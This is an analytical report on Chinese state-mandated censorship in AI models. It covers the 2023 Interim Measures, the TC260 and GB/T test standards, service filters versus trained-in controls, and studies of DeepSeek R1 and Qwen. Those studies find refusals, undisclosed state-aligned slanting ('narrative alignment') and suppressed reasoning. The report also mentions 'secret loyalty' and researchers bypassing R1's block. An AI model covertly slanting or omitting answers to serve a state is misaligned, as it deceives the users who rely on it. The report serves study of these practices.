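# State-mandated censorship in AI models: disclosed feature or hidden function?

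## The question and the concepts it needs

State-mandated censorship in AI models occurs when a developer makes a model refuse to discuss certain subjects, or omit or slant information about them, because a law or an official standard requires it. The best-known case is China. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* explains that a 2023 regulation requires generative AI services there to uphold "core socialist values", and that it covers every Chinese generative AI tool. Many Chinese companies also give their models away, so programmers in other countries can download and run models that decline to answer questions on some subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or give the Chinese government's account.

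People disagree about what to call this censorship. The US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) examined the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that its model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". Asked about DeepSeek's apparent censorship, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu pointed to the law: "all governments are managing it according to law, and China is no exception" (NBC News, *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*). On Liu's view the model's behaviour is a known consequence of a published rule, while the committee sees it as a concealed function in a product that Americans use.

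The dispute is narrower than it looks, because the House Select Committee on the CCP also cites the Chinese rule. In its full report, the committee complains that DeepSeek does not tell users "how specific outputs have been altered". A rule can be published while the answers it affects are unmarked, and much of the dispute depends on whether people who call the control open or hidden mean the rule or the answers.

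### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. A developer trains it on a large collection of writing to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). For the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the program takes the first five words and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.3 to "Paris". The training procedure then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which here is about 1.2. It shifts the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error; if the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.9, the error drops to about 0.1. The developer repeats this on a vast scale. Alibaba's Qwen foundation model, on which a Singaporean team built a model for Southeast Asian languages, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown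 large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

The model's internal numbers, called weights, hold whatever it has learned. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) states that DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion of them. Nobody can read weights the way they would read ordinary software. They contain no line of code that tells the model to avoid a subject, so an outsider discovers such a habit mostly by asking the model questions and studying its answers.

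After this first stage, a model continues text in any style it was trained on, including rude or false ones. Developers therefore adjust it further in post-training. They give it sample questions with the answers they want and train it to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to one question, and a training procedure shifts the model's weights towards the kind they preferred. Post-training teaches a chatbot to be polite and to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and it can also teach a political line. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes DeepSeek's methods, which include reinforcement learning from human feedback and keyword filters, as similar to those that Western developers use.

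### Who runs the model

Someone who opens DeepSeek's app uses a hosted service. The model runs on the company's servers, where the company can add a service filter, which is software around the model that blocks or deletes text. Models that people can download, run and modify themselves are called open-weight models. When someone runs the downloaded weights on a private machine, the company's service filter is absent, and the company can no longer watch or change what happens. A trained-in control is a habit that training put into the weights, so it is included in every copy. The term "open source" can mislead, because a developer may publish the weights but not the training data.

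Soon after R1 came out, Fortune (2025) reported that the hosted version censored sensitive subjects most actively, while an eight-billion-parameter version running on a MacBook Pro answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek had also released small Qwen and Llama models that incorporate R1's knowledge, and Fortune tested one of these. That model's answers prove little about the weights of R1 itself.

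In a middle arrangement, a company other than the developer hosts the downloaded weights. Microsoft, Google and Amazon began offering R1 on their cloud services within weeks of its release. DeepSeek's own filter is absent in this arrangement, though the host may add another.

Three parties therefore matter: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who builds a product on it for others to use; and the end user, who types the questions. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, gives two examples from the legal industry. Harvey, a legal technology firm, post-trained its model Tenet on top of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into its own system, then used that system to build a model for reviewing documents. A lawyer who uses either product deals with an American or Canadian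 brand and may never think about the developer in China.

Deployers have more power than end users to find and remove a control. In a comment republished by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Ben Brooks, a fellow there, pointed out that anyone can run R1 independently of DeepSeek, probe it and "unwind censorship". The AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 for this purpose. But a deployer has to suspect a control before looking for it, and care enough to pay for the work.

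### Refusal and narrative alignment

A content control is any measure that makes a model refuse to discuss a subject, omit information about it or slant its answers, regardless of who wanted the measure or why. For example, a developer applies a content control by training a health chatbot to decline every question about drug doses. A content control is state-mandated when the developer or provider applies it because a law or official standard requires it.

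Whether a user can notice the control depends on the form it takes. Suppose a government closes a newspaper over unpaid taxes, and a court later finds that the paper owed none. A user asks a model why the paper closed. If the model replies that it cannot discuss the matter, that is a refusal, and the user can see that something is missing. If it replies only that the paper closed over unpaid taxes, that is narrative alignment. The answer repeats the government's account and leaves out what contradicts it, without disclosing the omission. A user who doesn't know about the court ruling will take it for an ordinary answer.

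Researchers draw a similar line between "hard" censorship, meaning refusal, and "soft" censorship, meaning selective omission. Refusals are far easier to count, and some studies count only those. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) excludes historical revisionism and selective framing because they do not map onto refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examined how models handle political requests and found that 23% of answers in Chinese deflected, by sending the user to official channels or hedging heavily, compared with 2% in English. An audit that looked only for outright refusals would have missed these answers. Deflection falls somewhere between hard and soft censorship, since whether users notice it may depend on how attentively they read.

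*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) identifies a model's omissions by comparing its answers with those of other models. If 80% of the models mention a politician's crime and one model doesn't, that counts as an omission. GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, had omissions for 9% of 310 political figures. An omission alone is poor evidence of government influence, because the models with high omission rates also gave shorter answers on average, so some of the gaps may come from brevity. The method also cannot detect anything that most models leave out.

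### How far the models have spread

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following week the chipmaker Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value, the largest single-day loss in stock market history. Other Chinese companies turned to open releases. Baidu went from no releases in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to more than 100 in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). By March 2026 most Chinese labs were publishing their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a report for a US congressional commission.

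Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. A later Hugging Face count, reported in eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), gives Qwen alone about 2.045 billion downloads between January and July 2026. Over the same period Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million. The two counts are hard to reconcile, probably because they cover different sets of models. China's industry ministry claims more than 10 billion worldwide downloads for Chinese open models, according to the state newspaper People's Daily, which is well above the independent counts.

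Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Automated software downloads the same small model repeatedly, which inflates the totals, while a firm that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds a single download. Figures for actual use come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many competing models. Chinese models there handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, and People's Daily reports that they had held first place for 29 weeks. In July, Chinese models accounted for roughly 60% of American companies' token use on the platform, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

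However, OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, and most businesses do not. Nolan cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that only 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI in July paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%.

The share of derivatives built on Chinese models is the most telling measure of how far trained-in controls could spread, because a derivative is a new model made by adapting an old one and starts from its parent's weights. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites a think-tank study of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January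 and August. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, up from 22% in 2025. These shares don't measure how often people ask the models political questions. Much of their use is coding or document review, where a control on Taiwan may never take effect.

### Hidden, harmful, and in whose service

The House committee wrote in its summary that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates the results it presents to align with CCP propaganda". "Covertly" means that DeepSeek conceals what it does, "manipulates" implies that it wrongs the user, and the rest of the quotation identifies the CCP as the beneficiary. Any of these charges could be true without the others, so they need separate answers.

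Whether the control is hidden depends on who is supposed to know about it and what they are supposed to know. Anyone can look up the Chinese rule, but it is harder to find out how a particular company applies it. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), reports that DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer when the organisation asked about their data sources and moderation policies. A deployer who knowingly chose a Chinese model is also better placed to know about the control than a customer who sees only the deployer's brand.

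Under a voluntary United Nations norm on technology supply chains, states should prevent "harmful hidden functions" in products, so a function must be harmful as well as hidden for the norm to apply. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, American officials fear that wide use of Chinese models could draw American society towards Beijing's worldview, and that the models could contain backdoors, concealed means of extracting users' information. Evidence for one of these fears is not evidence for the other. The harm from a content control also depends on the user, since a refusal to discuss Tiananmen doesn't affect a programmer's work but may seriously hinder a history student's.

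Some researchers use the term "secret loyalty" for a model's undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, where someone has deliberately caused that tendency. A state-mandated control plainly implements a state's wishes. But a company that wants to promote the party's views might train the same refusals into its model as a company that only wants to avoid a penalty, and a user who saw only the answers could not tell which motive was behind them.

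## What Chinese law requires of AI models

The Chinese regulation at the centre of the dispute is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other state bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng call the Measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

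The government gave three reasons for the Interim Measures in an official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. The first was to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping and the Communist Party leadership; Xi had told the Politburo to foster AI innovation and guard against the risks. The second was that generative AI had brought problems with false information, personal data, data security and discrimination. The third was to implement existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, to protect national security and the public interest. Many governments would give the second reason. The answer doesn't mention criticism of the Party or disputed history, the subjects foreign critics complain about most.

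### Duties and scope

Article 4 applies to people who provide a generative AI service and also to people who use one. Its first item requires them to uphold the core socialist values and forbids content that Chinese laws and regulations prohibit. As examples it lists content that:

- incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image
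- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination
- is violent, obscene, or false and harmful.

The newsletter Pekingnology's translation says that services "shall not produce" such content. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) leaves out the verb that makes this a ban. Many countries also forbid some of this content, such as incitement to terrorism. Harm to the nation's image is a much wider category, because a true statement can cause it, such as an accurate account of a massacre by the army.

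Article 4(5) requires providers to take "effective measures to increase transparency", suited to the type of service, and to improve accuracy and reliability. The Measures don't define transparency. Article 10 requires providers to disclose which users and uses a service is meant for, and Article 12 requires them to label generated images and video as machine-made. No article requires a provider to tell users that it has withheld or altered an answer for political reasons.

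Under Article 2, the Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. A bank whose staff use a model to sort internal documents is therefore exempt for that use, but the Measures apply to any chatbot it puts on its website for Chinese customers.

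### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration, acting alone, had published a draft in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft covered research and development as well as public services, and required every provider to submit a security assessment before opening a service to the public. It set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches where no other law applied.

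The final text exempts development that does not serve the mainland public. It requires an assessment only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that the Measures leave undefined. It also drops the fine, although the authorities can still suspend a service, punish providers under other laws and pursue criminal cases. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, observed that many of the strictest controls had given way to the aim of promoting the AI industry, as Teng (2023) reported for the news agency AFP.

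Daum's observation fits the scope and penalties better than it fits the list of forbidden content. The drafters removed a ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, and they narrowed "false information" to information that is both false and harmful. But they also added harm to national security, national interests, the nation's image and social stability, none of which the draft had listed. The final text gave developers more freedom to experiment while adding political restrictions on what public chatbots could generate.

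The draft required a provider who discovered forbidden output to filter it and to retrain the model within three months so that it would not recur. The final Article 14 drops the deadline but keeps retraining among the remedies, along with removing the content and reporting it to the authorities. Retraining changes the weights, so a provider who follows this article may train the model itself to withhold content that the service's filter missed.

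The other edit concerns what providers must reveal. The draft required them to supply information "that could influence users trust or choices", including descriptions of the training data and the rules for its labellers. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, thought this set a very high standard of transparency at a time when American companies were growing more secretive. The final text omits the phrase about users' trust. Article 19 instead requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to officials who inspect them, and who must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential.

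### How a general phrase becomes a test

The Communist Party divides its twelve core socialist values into goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), goals for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and values for the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). Values such as harmony are too vague to judge a chatbot's answers by. Companies needed more definite criteria, and TC260, a Chinese standards committee, provided them in February 2024.

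TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as content that violates the core socialist values, and they closely follow the list in Article 4. None of the twelve values is among the eight, so in testing, upholding the values means avoiding a set of forbidden outputs.

The company then writes test questions for each risk and puts them to the model. Suppose one question invites the model to write a leaflet urging a province to secede. If the model writes the leaflet, the answer contains the risk of inciting separatism and fails. If it declines, or explains the constitutional position without urging anything, the answer passes. The company calculates the share of answers that contain none of the 31 risks. It runs similar checks on its training data and on the model's refusals, with these minimum figures:

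| What the company checks | Size of the question bank | Size of the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | none | 4,000 items | at least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | none | 10% of all the data | at least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
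| Questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords to help filter training data and screen what users type. The list should contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500. TC260 recommends updating the keywords weekly and the test questions monthly.

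The 90% mark allows many bad answers on politics. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 for each core-values risk, or 400 in all, so a random sample of 1,000 might contain about 200 of them. Because the mark allows 100 bad answers in total, a model could fail half of the core-values questions and still pass if it made no mistakes elsewhere. The separate refusal test is stricter, with a limit of 15 errors in 300, but it covers only questions that the company has decided the model should refuse.

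Because of the limit on over-refusal, a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese history. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". An answer that harms the nation's image still counts against the model in the 90% test. Where the truth is politically awkward, narrative alignment is a reliable way to satisfy both requirements.

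Some of TC260's wording encourages companies to slant answers about history, though it does not order them to. Providers must check what users type in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content, and must bring answers closer to "mainstream perception" as well as to common scientific knowledge. Many questions in the question banks may still be harmless, such as those about the dates of a dynasty.

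### The national standard of 2025

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is based on TC260's document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps most of the document's numbers but changes their status. The 90% pass mark is a requirement in the main text, while the keyword list, question banks and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard drops the requirement to guide models towards positive content but keeps the wording about mainstream perception.

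Under the appendix, question banks should now also cover every language a service supports, such as Chinese and English. A company that follows this advice will check how its chatbot answers political questions in English, even if most of its customers in China never use English.

GB/T standards are recommended rather than compulsory, but according to its introduction, this one supports the official filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. How strictly officials apply the standard is harder to establish. CSET, the American research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in the Chinese industry. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company know the rules well, because they helped draft the standard with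 a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find, for example by retraining. Chinese standard-setters thus treat a backdoor as a defect, while the same standard requires providers to keep politically forbidden content out of a model's answers.

### One filing from test to approval

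A hypothetical company in Chengdu has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the Chinese public. Since a general chatbot can influence public opinion, the company prepares a security assessment and a filing under Article 17. The results below are invented, but the steps and pass marks come from TC260's document.

The company first examines its training data. It must already have rejected any source whose content was more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. Reviewers read 4,000 random items and find 100 bad ones, a pass rate of 97.5%. Software checks a tenth of the data and finds 99% of that sample acceptable.

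Next the company tests the model's answers to 1,000 questions. TC260 requires it to test the model's original output, before any other processing, so the company can't use a service filter to remove bad answers before the count. Human reviewers accept 930 answers, or 93%. The company must also have a keyword check and a classification model (a program that sorts text into categories) judge samples of the same size, and each must accept at least 90%.

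The chatbot first fails on refusals, refusing only 270 of the 300 questions it should refuse when the minimum is 285. The company trains it on more examples of refusals and tests it again. It now refuses 291, but it has also started refusing questions about ordinary history, and it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, when the limit is 15. The company trains it again, this time including acceptable answers to history questions. The chatbot then refuses 288 of the questions it should refuse and 12 of those it should answer, so it passes.

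The company, or an outside assessor it hires, writes a report that marks each of TC260's provisions as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. If the company does the work itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and for the legal part of it. Failing one provision makes the overall result "partially met", and the company must explain the failure. The recommended sizes for keyword lists and question banks do not affect this result.

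Finally the company submits the report with its filing, and the authorities decide whether the service can open. In practice companies have treated the procedure as permission, although Chinese law calls it a filing, which suggests mere notification. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. They add that some of the eleven may have filed voluntarily.

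After approval, the company must employ people to monitor the service and must repeat the assessment after important updates to the model. TC260's 2024 text also required the company to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending them. The 2025 standard lets the company choose the threshold but requires it to announce the rule to users.

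### What outsiders can see

The Measures and both standards are public, and English translations are free online. A foreign researcher can therefore learn, for example, that a Chinese chatbot's keyword list should contain at least 200 entries on separatism. The register of approved services is also public.

The researcher can't find out what the 200 entries are, because neither standard requires a company to publish its keywords, its test questions, or its criteria for deciding that an answer harms the nation's image. Providers must tell users about the "limitations of the service" and summarize the models and algorithms they use. A notice that the chatbot avoids certain political subjects would fit under limitations, but the standards do not specifically require one.

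The criteria can also change while the published text stays the same. Zhang expected the regulator to interpret the core socialist values according to its political priorities. If an official calls a company about a new scandal, the company can add the names involved to its keyword list, and no public document will show the change. This limits how well someone who has read the law can predict any single answer, which matters for whether publishing a law amounts to disclosing a control.

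### Models released abroad

The Measures and the two standards do not require companies to put political controls into weights released abroad. The duties they impose concern services to the public in mainland China, and no clause mentions the export of weights. The Measures also apply to foreign services that reach users in China, and Article 20 allows the authorities to block those that break the rules. The Measures have no equivalent provision for Chinese models that reach users in other countries.

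The Measures do not settle whether a company provides a service to the mainland public when it posts weights on a public website, where people in China may be able to download them. They define a provider as someone who uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface. Publishing a file for others to run doesn't fit that definition easily, but a cautious company might not want to rely on that reading.

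The rules still make it likely that exported weights will contain the controls. Because the 90% test applies to a model's unprocessed output, a company has to get most of the required behaviour from the model itself. Training a second version without the controls would cost money, and no Chinese rule rewards a company for doing it. Developers also had a commercial reason to include the controls under TC260's 2024 document. It required a provider building a service on someone else's foundation model to choose one that its developer had already filed with the authorities, so a developer who wanted Chinese customers for its open weights needed a model that could pass. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this clause.

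The 2025 standard also covers models that a provider in China installs on users' own devices. It requires a security module on those devices, with keyword lists that update whenever the device goes online. A person outside China who downloads only the model's weights does not get this module.

The Chinese embassy's defence, that every government manages AI according to law, therefore fits some uses better than others. It is accurate for a chatbot in Shanghai. When an app serves Chinese and American users from the same system, the law requires the control for the Chinese users, and the company chooses to extend it to the Americans. When people download a model's weights, Chinese law explains why the company trained the control into the model, but the company decided to release that version abroad.

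## How the controls work inside a model and around it

Suppose a user in Toronto asks DeepSeek's app what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. DeepSeek can control the answer at four points, two of them before the user types anything.

Two controls shape the model's weights. The first is the selection of training data. A developer who keeps Chinese newspapers and leaves out foreign reports gets a model with one-sided knowledge of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The second is post-training, which can teach the model to refuse questions about it or to give the government's account.

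The other two opportunities are service filters. An input filter checks the question before the model receives it, and can return an error or a stock reply. An output filter checks the answer while the model is writing it. Chatbots display text as they produce it, so an output filter may flag an answer that the user is already reading. The app then replaces the text with a stock sentence.

If the user asks again with R1's downloaded weights on a rented server, only the controls in the weights can act.

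| Control | Hosted chatbot | Downloaded weights | What the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | acts | acts | gaps or a one-sided account |
| Post-training | acts | acts | a refusal or the government's account |
| Input filter | acts | absent | an error or a stock reply |
| Output filter | acts | absent | an answer that breaks off or disappears |

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found signs of both input and output filters. In February and March 2025 they sent 646 politically sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, to R1 through DeepSeek's own programming interface. For four topics the service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" with no reasoning and no answer, which is how an input filter would behave. For eight more it accepted the question and returned a blank response. An output filter could have removed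 those answers, though an ordinary fault could also have caused the blanks.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reproduces a case in which an AI agent was describing research on DeepSeek's censorship when its answer stopped mid-sentence. Next came a line in Chinese declining to answer for the time being and proposing a change of topic, and then an error message. The sudden break suggests that a filter cut off the answer, but the user had no way to check.

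DeepSeek acknowledges its filter in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gives safety results with and without a "risk control system". With the system on, R1's share of unsafe answers fell from over 20% to around 10%, and R1 rejected roughly a quarter of the questions. Those tests covered safety in general, so they don't show how much of the filtering is political. American companies filter too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's web interface shows users an answer only if separate moderation software has not flagged the content.

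Companies differ in how much they leave to the filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 10,030 prompts on sensitive subjects and counted only 13 clear refusals. They found the official web version much stricter, although they give no rate for it. Someone who tested only the download would have thought QwQ almost free of controls. The downloaded version of R1, by contrast, censored all 10,030 prompts, because the researchers had selected only prompts that it censored.

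### What R1's weights do with a sensitive question

Naseh and colleagues wanted to isolate the controls specific to R1. They took 96 topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, since most chatbots refuse to help with violence whether or not they censor political topics. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored.

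Harmful prompts had to be removed because refusals of them can be mistaken for political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of an older set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, because many asked for something dangerous.

The researchers sorted R1's responses into two types. In Type 1, a crude form of narrative alignment, R1 skips its usual reasoning and gives a standard positive reply about China. For example, when asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. In Type 2, R1 also skips its reasoning but refuses to answer. Type 1 made up 97.3% of the cases and Type 2 made up 2.7%.

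The team then gave the same prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, through Microsoft's Azure service. V3 gave Type 1 answers to 12.92% of them and Type 2 answers to 0.48%. V3 doesn't write out reasoning first, so the researchers judged only its answers.

The comparison understates how much V3 censors relative to R1, because the set leaves out any prompt that V3 censors and R1 does not. But selection doesn't fully explain R1's high rate. When the team wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects, R1 censored over 90% of the questions on each of 86 subjects. It censored 20 of the 30 on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored subject.

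R1's behaviour also depends on the form and language of the request. It summarised and translated 1,965 deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on the same subjects with no sign of censorship. A journalist could therefore get a faithful translation of a banned article from R1, then ask it directly about the article's subject and receive the party line. When the researchers translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi.

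### Reasoning that stops before it starts

A reasoning model such as R1 normally writes out intermediate steps before its answer, in a section that users can read. In both types of censored response, this section is empty, a pattern that Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) call thought suppression in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They studied a 70-billion-parameter model rather than the full R1. DeepSeek made the smaller model by distillation, which means training one model (here Meta's Llama) on a larger one's answers.

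The team wrote a program that needs no starting list to search for the topics a model refuses. They checked it on Tulu-3, a model whose developers publish their safety training data, and the program found most of the 36 topics that Tulu-3 had learned to refuse. In the DeepSeek model, it found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and the Chinese political system, among others. When the researchers asked the model directly to list its forbidden topics, its answer included none of the political ones.

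In a balanced set of 300 responses, thought suppression (empty reasoning) occurred in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with thought suppression were refusals. If half of the 300 were refusals, 144 of the 150 refusals had empty reasoning, and so did 96 of the 150 other answers. Some of those 96 were short replies to harmless questions, and others were long answers that followed official party positions. Empty reasoning is therefore a good sign that something unusual may be happening, but it isn't enough to identify a refusal.

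The researchers then tested whether thought suppression causes refusals. They took 100 harmless questions that the model would normally answer and forced it to skip its reasoning. It refused three, including one about types of tea. If skipping the reasoning were enough to cause a refusal, the model should have refused nearly all 100.

They also looked for a subtler effect in the model's scores for its next word. The gap between the scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" was on average 3.43 times as large without reasoning as with it, and they concluded that thought suppression makes refusal more likely. The ratio alone can't establish this, because it would be the same if "Sorry" scored one point below "Okay" with reasoning and 3.43 points below it without, which would make refusal less likely. The three refusals are easier to interpret and indicate a weak effect on harmless questions.

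On sensitive questions, the missing reasoning may matter more. Naseh and colleagues also bypassed the block in the full R1, and the model then reasoned and answered in full for 97.86% of their prompts. The selection of training data had evidently not removed R1's knowledge of most of these subjects.

The two teams disagree about the distilled models. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in responses to only 0.15% of their prompts on the same 70-billion-parameter model, and to no more than 0.30% on five smaller ones. This fits Fortune's experience with a model that answered freely on a laptop. Rager and colleagues had the model draft requests for help on each topic and then carry them out, and they counted refusals at either stage. Their test may have caught behaviour that plain questions missed. It is still unclear how much of R1's control survives distillation.

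Qiu and colleagues examined cases where R1 does reason. For each topic, they counted how many of its keywords appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer. If the reasoning contained four keywords and the answer one, the score was 25%. R1 scored zero on 72 of the 646 topics, meaning that it reasoned about the topic but used none of its keywords in the answer. Most of these 72 topics concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, scored zero.

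A keyword count can miss a topic discussed in other words, but the contrast with the comparison topics is hard to dismiss. The team's second measure is weaker. They gave R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and listed the words missing from R1's real answer. "Transparency" was missing for 52 topics about specific events, but bland words such as "dimension" and "core" were missing even more often, which suggests that part of the difference was stylistic. V3 also has its own controls, so it is a poor standard for an uncensored answer.

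Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's hosted service, so they could not tell whether the model's training or a filter had kept the material out of the answers. A user who read the reasoning could at least notice that the answer had left something out.

### Newer models refuse less and slant more

Developers have released many newer models since R1. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine small open-weight models that handle both images and text, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. An AI judge marked an answer as state-aligned if it promoted the government's account over the documented facts. One model, for instance, described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade. The clearest trend was in four successive models from Alibaba:

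| Model | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The exact rates are uncertain. Three human experts often disagreed about which answers were state-aligned, and the AI judge caught only 44% of the answers that most of them had marked, so the true rates are probably higher. The typical answer also grew from 203 characters to 806 across the four models, and a longer answer has more room for a slanted sentence. Neither the judge's misses nor the longer answers are enough to explain the sevenfold rise. A search for typical refusal phrases would have found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers.

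*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports the same shift in text. Qwen2.5 refused one of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3 refused four, and two versions of Qwen3.5 refused none. An AI judge scored how closely the answers followed the party line on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00. With only 16 questions and a single AI judge, this would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the much larger study by Yang and colleagues.

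Not every Chinese company follows Alibaba's approach. Frank also tested 38 models on 32 questions about China and 32 matched questions about Western history, such as the shooting of students at Kent State. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the questions about China 74 percentage points more often than the Western ones. The gap was 9 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and a DeepSeek-V3 model from March 2025 showed no such bias. Amazon's Nova had a gap of 38 points, which nobody has explained. In an earlier round with only eight questions, Kimi K2's gap was 88 points, which shows that a handful of prompts is too few to judge a model by.

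The newer studies confirm that Chinese open-weight models contain political controls, and that refusals are a small and often shrinking part of them. They don't establish whether thought suppression persists, because Yang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the two models that had it.

### Deliberate training or inherited bias

Deliberate post-training can put a political slant into a model's weights. A model can also learn the official account from its training text, because censors have removed so much of the competing material from the Chinese internet. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* cites research showing that training collections include state-controlled media, and that such text leads models to give more favourable portrayals of the leaders and institutions it promotes.

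Some of the slant is certainly inherited. The two non-Chinese models that Yang and colleagues tested, one of them Meta's Llama, gave state-aligned answers in 1.6% of trials in English and 6.4% in Chinese. Meta had no evident reason to train Llama to give such answers. The Chinese models gave them in 7.1% of trials in English and 18.7% in Chinese. Asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of a state-aligned answer by about 3.7, with a similar effect in both groups.

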